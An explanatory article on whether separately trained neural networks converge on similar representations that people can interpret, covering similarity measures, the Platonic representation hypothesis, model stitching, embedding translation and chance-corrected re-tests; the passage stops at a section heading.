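# Do Neural Networks Converge on Representations People Can Read? Convergence as Evidence about Stronger Models

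## The argument from convergence to readable successors

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets through repeated small corrections. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but not the computation the network ends up performing. Interpretability research tries to work out what that computation is. It has found that networks trained separately by different teams often come to handle the same inputs in similar ways, and that people can understand some of what the networks have in common. Some people draw the hopeful conclusion that if stronger networks keep converging, their internal workings should stay legible too. Other researchers accept much of the evidence but doubt the forecast. Who is right depends on what converges, why it converges, and what "legible" means, so we need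 to define the terms first.

### What a network holds inside

A neural network processes an input in layers of small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The representation of an input is the vector (ordered list) of activations it produces in a layer. The word also covers the geometry that many such vectors form together. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) illustrates this with animal names. In a language model, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" probably lie close together, while the vector for "jellyfish" points in another direction. The twelfth neuron in one network has nothing to do with the twelfth neuron in another, so comparing their vectors number by number makes no sense, but one can compare the overall shapes of their clusters of animal vectors. Convergence means that separately trained networks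 become more similar in this way.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of image classifiers, mainly InceptionV1. They describe curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars from windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

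In the layer after that, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced it in a tiny network that must represent five features in two dimensions. When many features are active at once, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is rarely active, the network stores more of them at narrower angles. This causes some interference, but only occasionally, because the features are seldom active together, and a final step that sets negative values to zero filters out part of the noise. Superposition makes single neurons hard to read. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

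A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, each f(x) is how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and b is a constant offset. The dictionary usually holds many more directions than the layer has neurons, and a penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model. The layer had 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features. One of these features fires on DNA sequences, but no single neuron responds specifically to DNA. Even the neuron whose activity follows the DNA feature most closely fires mostly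 on other text.

### Three grades of "readable"

A representation is readable if people, with tools, can say correctly what it encodes. This definition covers three tasks of very different difficulty, which we can call detection, naming and accounting.

Detection means that a probe can find a concept people already have. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to activations using labelled examples, such as photographs with and without dog heads. If the probe sorts new photographs correctly, the information is present in the layer, but the network may not have a feature for it. Olah (2023) explains this with the same example in *Interpretability Dreams*. The layers just before the one with a dog-head detector contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can add these up into a "dog detector" that the network has not yet built. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also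 urge care about what follows from the mere presence of information in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label, a limit that matters a good deal for stronger models.

Naming means that people can look at a feature and say what it encodes, even if nobody was looking for it. Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and coarse texture on the other. The explanation turned out to be simple, as the contrast helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. So people can name features that go at least a little beyond the concepts they already had.

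Bricken and colleagues tested whether a person could name the features in their dictionary. An annotator scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The annotator saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons look consistent on their strongest examples but not on weaker ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and the sample covered only 162 features and neurons, but neither fact can explain a gap this wide.

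Accounting, the most demanding grade, means that the named features account for most of the computation behind a behaviour. Bricken and colleagues came closest to quantifying this. They replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The damage was 21% of the damage from deleting the layer's output, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

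These percentages are easy to overinterpret because they count every feature in the dictionary, including those that nobody can name cleanly. The team also expected each further percentage point to require more and more features. A fairer test would replace the real activations with those a reader would predict from the written explanations. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a naive version of this test would cost $12,500 to $25,000, at 2023 rates, for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens (word fragments).

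Accounting has worked on a very small scale. Olah and colleagues used their understanding of a curve-detecting circuit, one family of neurons in an early layer of one image classifier, to write its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

The grade a person needs depends on the use. Detection may be enough to watch for a known warning sign, but only accounting would come close to supporting a claim such as that a model will never lie. Olah names the ability to support such claims as a long-term goal, and suggests that it might take a complete set of features, so that one could reason about everything the model might do.

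### Universality, Platonic representations and natural abstractions

Writers on convergence often run three hypotheses together.

Olah and colleagues proposed, as a speculative claim, that different networks learn the same features and circuits. This claim is called universality. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), following Bereska and Gavves, distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. Under the strong version, all models must arrive at certain basic computational building blocks, while under the weak one, models learn similar features when their tasks, data and architectures are similar.

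*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, whether they learn from pictures or from text. The hypothesis concerns geometry, meaning which inputs a network represents as close together, and it could hold for two networks that have no matching neurons.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the world favours certain high-level concepts, so a wide range of minds will learn them, and that these are roughly the concepts people use. The introductory website AISafety.info gives the example of a wheel. Describing its atoms exactly would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but its effect on distant things depends on only a handful, such as those for its shape and rotation.

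Only the natural abstraction hypothesis, of the three, refers to people. Two networks could share every feature, or represent exactly the same inputs as similar, and still organise the world in a way no person could follow. An argument from universality or the Platonic hypothesis therefore needs another premise to conclude that people can read the representations.

### The argument in steps

With that premise written out, the hopeful argument goes as follows.

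1. Current networks converge: separately trained ones come to represent inputs in similar ways.
2. What they converge on is readable.
3. The cause of the convergence persists as capability grows.
4. So successors, meaning future models more capable than those that supplied the evidence, will be readable.

The steps of the argument come from different sources. Huh and colleagues argue that representations are converging and will continue to do so. They offer three reasons why convergence should grow with scale. A network that must do more tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, a bias that Huh and colleagues suppose gets stronger with size. Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that a vision model and a language model align "because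 they're both shadows of the same world". He and his co-authors discuss consequences such as training on mixed data, translating between images and text, and reducing false statements, but they do not promise that people will be able to read the representations.

The second step comes from interpretability researchers. After long inspection, Olah and colleagues concluded that the typical neuron, or at least the typical well-chosen direction, is understandable. They suspected that the universality hypothesis was true but called their evidence for it anecdotal. Three years later, Olah wrote that each universal feature gives "a stable foothold in the future models we study". AISafety.info goes furthest, saying that if superintelligences reliably use roughly human concepts, there is no fundamental barrier to interpreting them. The site adds that nobody has data on systems that surpass people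 in all areas.

The argument has gaps even if its explanation for convergence is correct. One is in the phrase "what they converge on", because networks are only partly similar, and the similar part may be less important to read. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models agree closely in the layers that take in the input and much less in the late layers, after the model has reached its answer. On that evidence, findings about input processing should carry over to other models, but findings about late-stage reasoning probably will not.

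Another weakness is that the argument works only if "readable" means the same thing in the second step and the conclusion. Evidence that people can name many features of today's networks supports, at most, a prediction that they will be able to name features of those networks' successors. It cannot show that people will have the full account of those successors that a safety guarantee would need.

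The argument must also cover the features that a successor adds. Even if every feature researchers have named so far reappears, the successor may have many others, and its extra ability may well depend on those. They are covered only if the pressures towards convergence favour concepts that people can grasp, and Huh and colleagues do not mention human understanding in any of their three reasons for convergence. It is not safe to assume that readability rises with ability, either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares about 6,000 sparse-autoencoder features across six vision models, and its title warns against equating capability with interpretability.

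### The rival conclusion

On the rival view, networks do converge, and their shared features may be readable, but the hopeful argument is wrong about the cause. Today's networks have similar architectures and objectives, and they learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. This similar training produces similar features, which look familiar because the data came from people. If so, convergence among current models is little evidence about their successors, unless those successors are trained in the same way.

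Weak universality is the technical form of this position. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts it as a working assumption in order to treat results on one openly available model as indicative for others. Quanta Magazine describes a closely related worry. If the stronger models trained on a dataset are more alike, they may just be better at picking up that dataset's quirks. Agreement between models trained on different data, or different kinds of data, would be better evidence for a common world behind the data.

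Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the Platonic paper's four authors, thinks that even its comparison of image and text models falls short. He points out that the pictures and captions used were designed to contain much the same information, whereas most of what people see is harder to put into words. He disputes the extent of the convergence more than its cause, but his objection leads to the same caution. Huh and colleagues concede part of the rival case, writing that researchers often set out to build systems that imitate human reasoning, and that this could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

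The strongest version of this view, that human text and photographs explain all convergence, does not fit results from materials scientists at Imperial College London. They found that seven models of how atoms interact organise atomic environments in remarkably similar ways, although nobody wrote captions for those environments. A defender can answer that the models had similar targets to learn. That may be true, but it explains the similarity without appealing to human culture.

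The two sides disagree most clearly about a successor that learns mainly from sources other than human records, such as its own trial and error. If the world's structure drives the convergence, such a system should keep the familiar features, but if human data drives it, those features may fade or survive only where they remain useful.

### Why the disagreement matters

Interpretability research takes years and can only be done on models that exist, while people worry most about models that are more capable and more autonomous. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. If features and circuits carry over from one model to the next, each finding also helps to close the gap for later models. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features that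 researchers could consult for any network. If little carries over, they wrote, the field would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allowed that some lessons might transfer and others might not.

Safety work needs conclusions that hold in conditions nobody has tested. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. To serve that purpose, the analysis has to hold on inputs unlike those that produced it. Encouragingly, features the team had extracted from text alone also responded sensibly to images, though the paper cautions against inferring much from this. Testing an analysis on unfamiliar inputs to the same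 model is also less demanding than testing it on a new and stronger model.

Direct evidence shows that some tools can move between existing models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took read-outs for the correctness of an answer and the sentiment of a review from one language model and used them in others, with models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. With a suitable set of unlabelled prompts to link the two models, the transferred read-outs worked nearly as well as ones made in the receiving model. The read-outs only detect concepts people already had, but the method would save a good deal of labour if it continued to work. However, all of these models learned largely from human text, so we would expect this result under both the hopeful argument and its rival.

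## The Platonic representation hypothesis and its original evidence

The hopeful argument starts from the claim that current networks converge. The best-known evidence for that claim comes from Huh and colleagues, who compared vision models with one another and with language models trained only on text. Their results depend a good deal on the similarity measure, so this section describes the measures first.

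### Comparing networks that share no axes

Researchers can compare the shapes that two networks' vectors form even when one network turns a photograph into 512 numbers and the other turns it into 768. The distance between two photographs' vectors is a single number however many neurons the layer has, so researchers can run the same photographs through both networks, record the similarity of every pair in each, and compare the two tables. Neuroscientists use the same method because they rarely know which neuron in one brain corresponds to which in another. *Representational geometry*, a review from that field, calls it the "representational dissimilarity trick".

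Comparing distances deliberately ignores some information, because reordering a network's neurons or rotating all its vectors together leaves every distance unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a measure should ignore these changes and uniform changes of scale, but not every reversible linear transformation. A measure that ignored all such transformations could give the same score whatever a layer represents, once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs.

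In a made-up example of how the scores work, network A has one neuron, network B has two, and both process the same six photographs. "Nearest" means nearest by straight-line distance.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | (0, 0) | wolf, cat | cat, bicycle | 1/2 |
| wolf | 1 | (0, 4) | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2/2 |
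| cat | 3 | (0, 1) | wolf, dog | dog, bicycle | 1/2 |
| bicycle | 7 | (2, 0) | car, bus | dog, cat | 0/2 |
| car | 9 | (5, 0) | bus, bicycle | bus, bicycle | 2/2 |
| bus | 10 | (6, 0) | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 2/2 |

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual kNN) is the average of the last column. If S_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in network A, and S_B(i) the same set in network B, then for n inputs

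mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

Here k is 2, and the score is (½ + 1 + ½ + 0 + 1 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. Two unrelated networks would share on average k/(n − 1) of their neighbours by chance, which is 0.4 in this case. Mutual kNN ignores the order of the neighbours, so the wolf scores 1 even though the dog and the cat have swapped places. It also ignores how far apart the items are, so the score would not change if the car and the bus were a hundred times further from the animals in network B.

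Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses every pair. Six photographs make 15 pairs, so each network yields a list of 15 distances d(i, j), and

RSA = correlation between the ranks of d_A(i, j) and the ranks of d_B(i, j), over all pairs i < j

For the example, this gives 0.69. RSA uses only the ranks of the distances, so their sizes don't matter as long as their order stays the same. Some researchers correlate the distances themselves, in which case the sizes do matter. Most pairs in a varied collection are of unrelated things, so RSA depends heavily on whether two networks rank the distances between unrelated things similarly, such as whether both place a dog further from a bus than a cat from a car.

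Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products in place of distances. The researcher first subtracts each neuron's average activation, and then computes the inner product of every pair of inputs, Kᵢⱼ in network A and Lᵢⱼ in network B. In its common linear form,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, if one treats each table as a long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. For the six photographs it is 3,240/√(8,100 × 1,756), or 0.86, much higher than the other two scores. Kornblith and colleagues' algebra explains why. The top of the fraction equals

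Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

where the u's and v's are the main patterns of variation across the inputs in each network, and λ and μ are the amounts of variance they carry. Large patterns therefore dominate. Both networks spread the photographs out from animals to vehicles, and CKA mostly registers that agreement. It hardly notices that the bicycle has moved next to the dog, which cost the networks a good deal of their mutual kNN score.

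So the same two networks can look very similar or only moderately similar, depending on the measure. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that RSA and CKA scores also change when a network duplicates some features or scales them unequally, so networks that hold equivalent information may not score high.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA by training ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights and checking which layer of one copy was most similar to each layer of another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several methods based on canonical correlation, an older statistical technique. But the copies shared mainly their largest directions of variation. In the layer just before the output, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as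 the number of image categories. Explaining the whole computation would also require reading the remaining dimensions, where the copies matched less well.

### Vision models compared with one another

Huh and colleagues measured 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These ranged in size from "tiny" to "giant" and were trained in several ways. Almost all the rest were residual networks, an older design, trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell related views of an image from unrelated ones. One residual network was untrained, with random weights.

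To measure ability, the team used 19 classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. They fitted a simple linear classifier to each model's representations and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. To measure similarity, they computed mutual kNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places from a different dataset than the tasks.

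Models that solved more of the tasks were more similar to one another. The most capable models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. When Huh and colleagues repeated the comparison with other similarity measures, most of these ranked the pairs of models in much the same order.

The cluster could reflect shared training on ordinary photographs as well as shared ability, and the study did not separate the two. Sixty of the 78 models were contrastive residual networks that differed largely in their training images, many of them synthetic. A network trained on few real photographs may do badly on the tasks and also represent photographs oddly.

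### Language models compared with vision models

Comparing vision models with language models avoids part of this problem, because the two learned from different kinds of data. The comparison needs some way to present the same thing to both, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then tested whether images that a vision model put close together had captions that a language model put close together. They again set k to 10.

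The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers trained in five ways. Some learned to classify images, some learned to fill in hidden patches, and the DINOv2 models learned to represent images without labels. CLIP models learned to match images with captions, and the last group were CLIP models trained further to classify images.

To compute each score, the team averaged a language model's activations over all the words of a caption, because the last word's activations alone did not give a strong signal. They cut off extreme activations and scaled all vectors to the same length. Nobody knew in advance which layers should match, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest value.

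The better a language model predicted ordinary web text, the more its neighbourhoods agreed with those of the vision models, and the relation was nearly linear. More capable vision models also agreed better with language models. The CLIP models scored highest, as expected from their training on captions, and fine-tuning them for classification lowered their scores. The scores of models such as DINOv2 are better evidence for the hypothesis, because those models were trained without captions.

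In a larger group of language models, those more aligned with DINOv2 also did better on language tasks. Scores on a test of common sense again rose roughly linearly with alignment, while scores on school mathematics problems rose more abruptly. Neither result shows that alignment causes ability, since stronger language models could be better at everything, including matching DINOv2's representations.

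Huh and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments on what the models' representations might have in common. In one, they had a language model shorten very detailed image captions to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment. This fits the idea that representations of a caption and an image can match only on information that the caption and image both contain.

In the other experiment, the team recorded which colours tend to occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those often found together were close. They also arranged 20 colour words by their distances in two language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space whose distances follow human perception. Unusually, this comparison included people, and what the models had in common also resembled human perception. But 20 colour words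 make a small test, and physical light, human eyes and human colour vocabulary are already closely linked.

### How much agreement the scores show

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, on a scale that goes up to 1, so even the best-matched models shared, on average, fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues ask whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences, and leave the question open.

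The number is less discouraging than it looks, because with 1,024 items, luck alone would give about 0.01 for a fixed pair of layers. The measure is also strict, since an image that ranks tenth in one model and eleventh in the other counts as a complete miss. However, keeping the best of many layer pairs raises the score that luck can produce. Later studies examined how this chance score depends on the width and depth of the networks and the size of the dataset. From the original numbers, one can be fairly confident that the models share something but differ in most of their fine detail.

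The result also depends on the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They then built a family of scores between CKA and mutual kNN, which apply the CKA calculation only to each item's nearest neighbours. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours from the full 1,024. They defend the local measure by arguing that exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates may not matter. This is reasonable if the question is which things a network groups together, but it makes the finding narrower than the phrase "a shared model of reality" suggests. The models increasingly agree on which items are most alike, but much less clearly on how the groups relate to one another.

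"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes other limits on convergence. Pictures and sentences do not carry the same information. No text fully conveys the experience of a total solar eclipse, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper suggests that in such cases alignment can rise only as far as the shared information allows. It also reports that the same degree of convergence had not been seen in every field, such as robotics, where researchers have no standard way to represent the state of the world. Systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge at all, because a shortcut that has little to do with reality may serve that purpose better. This exception could matter for stronger models if some of them owe their strength to specialised training.

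### Stitching networks together

A high similarity score doesn't show whether one network could use another's representations. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests this directly. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) and explained what it adds to measures such as CKA.

The experimenter takes two trained networks, A and B, and freezes their weights. An image goes through the first few layers of B, then through one small new layer, and then through the remaining layers of A. Only the new layer learns anything. The result is the stitching penalty, the amount by which the combined network does worse than A:

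penalty = min over s of Loss(A_top ∘ s ∘ B_bottom) − Loss(A)

Here s is the new layer. It has to be simple, or it could learn to compute what the replaced layers computed. For convolutional image networks, Bansal and colleagues let it mix the channels at each position in the image but not move information between positions. As a check, they stitched the first layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, particularly when they replaced many layers, so the new layer could not make up for the replaced layers by itself.

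Bansal and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For several designs, they could join two such networks at any layer, and error rose by no more than about 3 percentage points. On the much larger ImageNet collection, networks that had learned their features without labels could replace the early or late layers of one trained with labels, and error rose by up to 5 points. In a smaller version of that experiment the increase never exceeded 3 points, although CKA between the same networks varied from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Someone who saw only the lower CKA scores might have concluded that the networks had little in common.

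The gap arises partly because CKA compares everything in a layer, including features that later layers don't use. Bansal and colleagues imagine appending 1,000 random numbers to a representation. CKA would drop, but a stitching layer could discard the random numbers. Stitching therefore measures agreement on what matters for the task, in easily understood units such as percentage points of error.

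Unlike a symmetric similarity score, stitching can give different results depending on which network supplies the early layers. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, even though the weaker network's later layers had not been trained on the stronger one's features. Wider networks likewise improved narrower ones, but not the other way round. This is the original evidence most relevant to the question about successors, because it shows that a somewhat better network can have better versions of features a weaker one already uses. However, the networks differed only slightly in ability, shared a design and were trained on the same kind of photographs. A stitching layer would also discard any new features that the older network could not use, just as it discards random numbers, so a low penalty would not reveal them.

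Training details also mattered more in later layers. When Bansal and colleagues trained networks only to tell objects from animals, or gave half of the images random labels, the first half of the layers still worked about as well as those of a normal network, but the later layers did not. All their experiments concerned vision.

*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) extends the method and reports that networks can sometimes be stitched without training a new layer. The approach describes each input by its similarities to a shared set of reference examples, so that both networks express it in the same terms. Huh and colleagues report that this let part of a network trained on English text work with part of one trained on French. Researchers compared the materials models from Imperial in a similar way, using shared reference arrangements of atoms, and could also stitch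 pieces of those models together.

### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Stitching needs training data for the task, and mutual kNN, RSA and CKA all need the same or matched inputs in both networks. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs neither. It works with text embeddings, the single vectors that search engines and similar systems use to summarise a passage. Vec2vec learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without data on which vectors belong to the same text.

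They propose a "strong" Platonic hypothesis that networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, but different architectures and datasets, share enough structure to make such a translation possible. This is weaker than the original hypothesis because it does not cover pictures and text together. It is also stronger, because it requires the shapes of the two clouds of vectors to be distinctive enough to match regions of one to regions of the other.

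For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues used a million short passages from one model and a different million from the other, all drawn from a dataset of search questions and Wikipedia answers. Each model gets an input adapter A, which maps its vectors into a common space, and an output adapter B, which maps them back out. A shared network T sits in between. A vector from the first model reaches the second by the route

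F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

The training uses no correct translations as examples, so it relies on indirect objectives. A second set of networks is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started, and translation should preserve the inner products between vectors. When the team removed parts of this scheme in a test on one pair of models, the translator no longer found the right vectors.

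They then tested it on 65,536 new passages, in batches of 8,192. For each translated vector, they checked whether the nearest genuine vector in the second model came from the same passage. Across the 20 translations among five text models, the share that matched ranged from 82% to 100%. The cosine similarity between a translation and its target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

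Some of these successes were easy. Three of the five models build on the same earlier language model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. Translation between different model families is a better test. Before translation, the embeddings of IBM's Granite and those of GTR, which builds on a model called T5, matched no better than chance, with the right passage ranking about 4,169th of 8,192 on average. After translation, its average rank was 1.19.

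Vec2vec recovers which passages correspond from geometry alone, whereas mutual kNN, a similarity score, can only compare how two models arrange passages that a researcher has already matched. The translations also keep some of the meaning. Jha and colleagues took embeddings of 50 company emails, translated them, and applied a tool that reconstructs text from embeddings. For some pairs of models, the output revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, according to an AI judge. They present this mainly as a security risk, since someone who stole a database of embeddings could learn about the documents behind it. It is also modestly encouraging for interpretability, because a tool made for a familiar model worked on translated vectors from an unfamiliar one.

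The translator did worse on data further from its training data. On medical records, it found the exact match for between 1% and 60% of vectors when the models came from different families. That is far above chance, but well short of universal translation. When translating to and from the text embeddings of CLIP, which had learned partly from images, it found anywhere from 72% of exact matches to almost none. Training was also unstable, so the team ran it from several starting points and kept the best run. They regard their results as a lower bound that better methods will raise, which is plausible. But all of these models learned from human text, so the results fit the rival view equally well.

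### Human brain recordings

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) later ran a similar experiment on brains in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs, seeing each photograph up to three times. For each person separately, they trained an encoder to give similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's vectors into another's, using photographs that the two people had not both seen.

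For this they used *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a simpler, linear alternative to vec2vec. It groups each person's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by their relative positions, and then refines the rotation step by step. A rotation cannot stretch or bend a geometry, so it can align two people's vectors only if their geometries are already very similar.

The researchers held out 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's translated response to a photograph, they ranked another person's responses by similarity. The correct response had an average rank of 2.70, compared with 258 by chance, and ranked first 78% of the time. When they combined all the rotations into a single shared space, the average rank improved to 2.11 and the correct response ranked first 82% of the time. Rotations they fitted using matched photographs did slightly better, with an average rank of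 1.68.

The same team gives two reasons for caution. First, all eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have produced some of the common geometry. Second, a high retrieval rate does not require identical geometry. For the person with the clearest data, repeated viewings of a photograph matched 99% of the time, although the correlation between the two full sets of distances was only 0.60. The second reason also applies to vec2vec, because finding the right vector among thousands is easier than reproducing all of its relations to the others.

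The finding also concerns agreement between people. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used matched data to link brains with artificial networks. They fitted maps from four models to each person's responses to the same photographs. Their most flexible maps reached an average rank of 5.86 at best, and maps that could do little more than rotate reached 13.33. The models therefore hold a good deal of information about how people respond to pictures, but their arrangement of it resembles a human brain's less than two human brains' arrangements resemble each other.

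## Re-tests of the hypothesis with corrected measures and larger datasets

Huh and colleagues' main result is that stronger language models agree more with vision models. They tested this on 1,024 captioned images and searched for the best-matching layers. In 2026, one team re-tested the result with similarity scores corrected for chance, and another re-tested it with millions more images. Both teams still found that vision and language models have something in common, but they describe it differently. Two further papers, from September and October 2026, dispute how to interpret the two teams' results.

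### How luck favours large networks

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score two unrelated networks would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for CKA, this chance level depends on the size of the networks.

To see why, suppose a researcher shuffles the captions, so that each image goes with a random one. CKA adds up terms of the form λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩², one for each pattern of variation in network A combined with each pattern in network B. After the shuffle the patterns have nothing to do with each other, but two lists of n numbers are almost never perfectly uncorrelated, and squaring stops positive and negative accidents from cancelling. Each squared overlap averages 1/(n − 1), so networks with more patterns collect more accidental agreement. The average comes to

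chance CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1), where P = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write it. P is the effective number of directions in which a network's vectors vary, so it equals 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions. With 1,024 inputs, two networks with P = 100 would score about 0.10 by luck, and two with P = 400 would score about 0.39. Wider networks have room for a larger P, and the widest in this comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Mutual kNN largely avoids the problem, because its chance level stays at about 0.01 however wide the networks are.

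Depth adds a second source of luck, because Huh and colleagues kept only the best score from all pairs of layers. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model offer 384 pairs of layers, while models with 24 and 80 layers offer 1,920, and the best of 1,920 lucky scores tends to beat the best of 384. For M pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues prove that

average best chance score ≤ μ + C σ √(log M)

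where μ is the chance level of a single pair, σ describes how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. The growth is slow, but it comes on top of the effect of width, and deeper models are usually wider too. When the team compared "networks" made of random numbers, the best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with two.

### Correcting the scores

The remedy Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure luck directly. They shuffle the pairing of images and captions, use the same shuffle for every layer, repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers, and record the result. Many repetitions give a null distribution, the range of scores that the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. With 200 shuffles, they sort the 200 results together with the real one and take the 191st smallest of the 201 as a threshold τ. Unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time.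 The calibrated score is

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

so a perfect match still scores 1. The following made-up numbers show how this can remove one trend and leave another.

| Pair of networks | Measure | Raw score s | Threshold τ | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | CKA | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20/0.70 = 0.29 |
| large | CKA | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15/0.55 = 0.27 |
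| small | mutual kNN | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08/0.98 = 0.08 |
| large | mutual kNN | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14/0.98 = 0.14 |

The larger networks have higher raw CKA, but their threshold rises even more, so the calibrated score falls slightly. For mutual kNN, the threshold hardly changes, and the score still increases after calibration.

Gröger and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They used Huh and colleagues' 1,024 images and captions to compare 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one network's vectors fit the other's after a rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual kNN it stayed near 0.85. Video models gave a similar result, with no trend in CKA but a clear one in mutual kNN for the two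 largest video encoders.

The team says the trend in global measures "largely disappears", which is about the strongest claim a correlation of 0.45 supports. Losing the trend would not show that models share little overall, because two models can have a good deal in common even if stronger models have no more in common than weaker ones.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only inputs lying close together. It showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They named it after Plato's student Aristotle because he wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because networks with identical geometry must have identical neighbourhoods,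 but the reverse is not true.

### Adding millions of images

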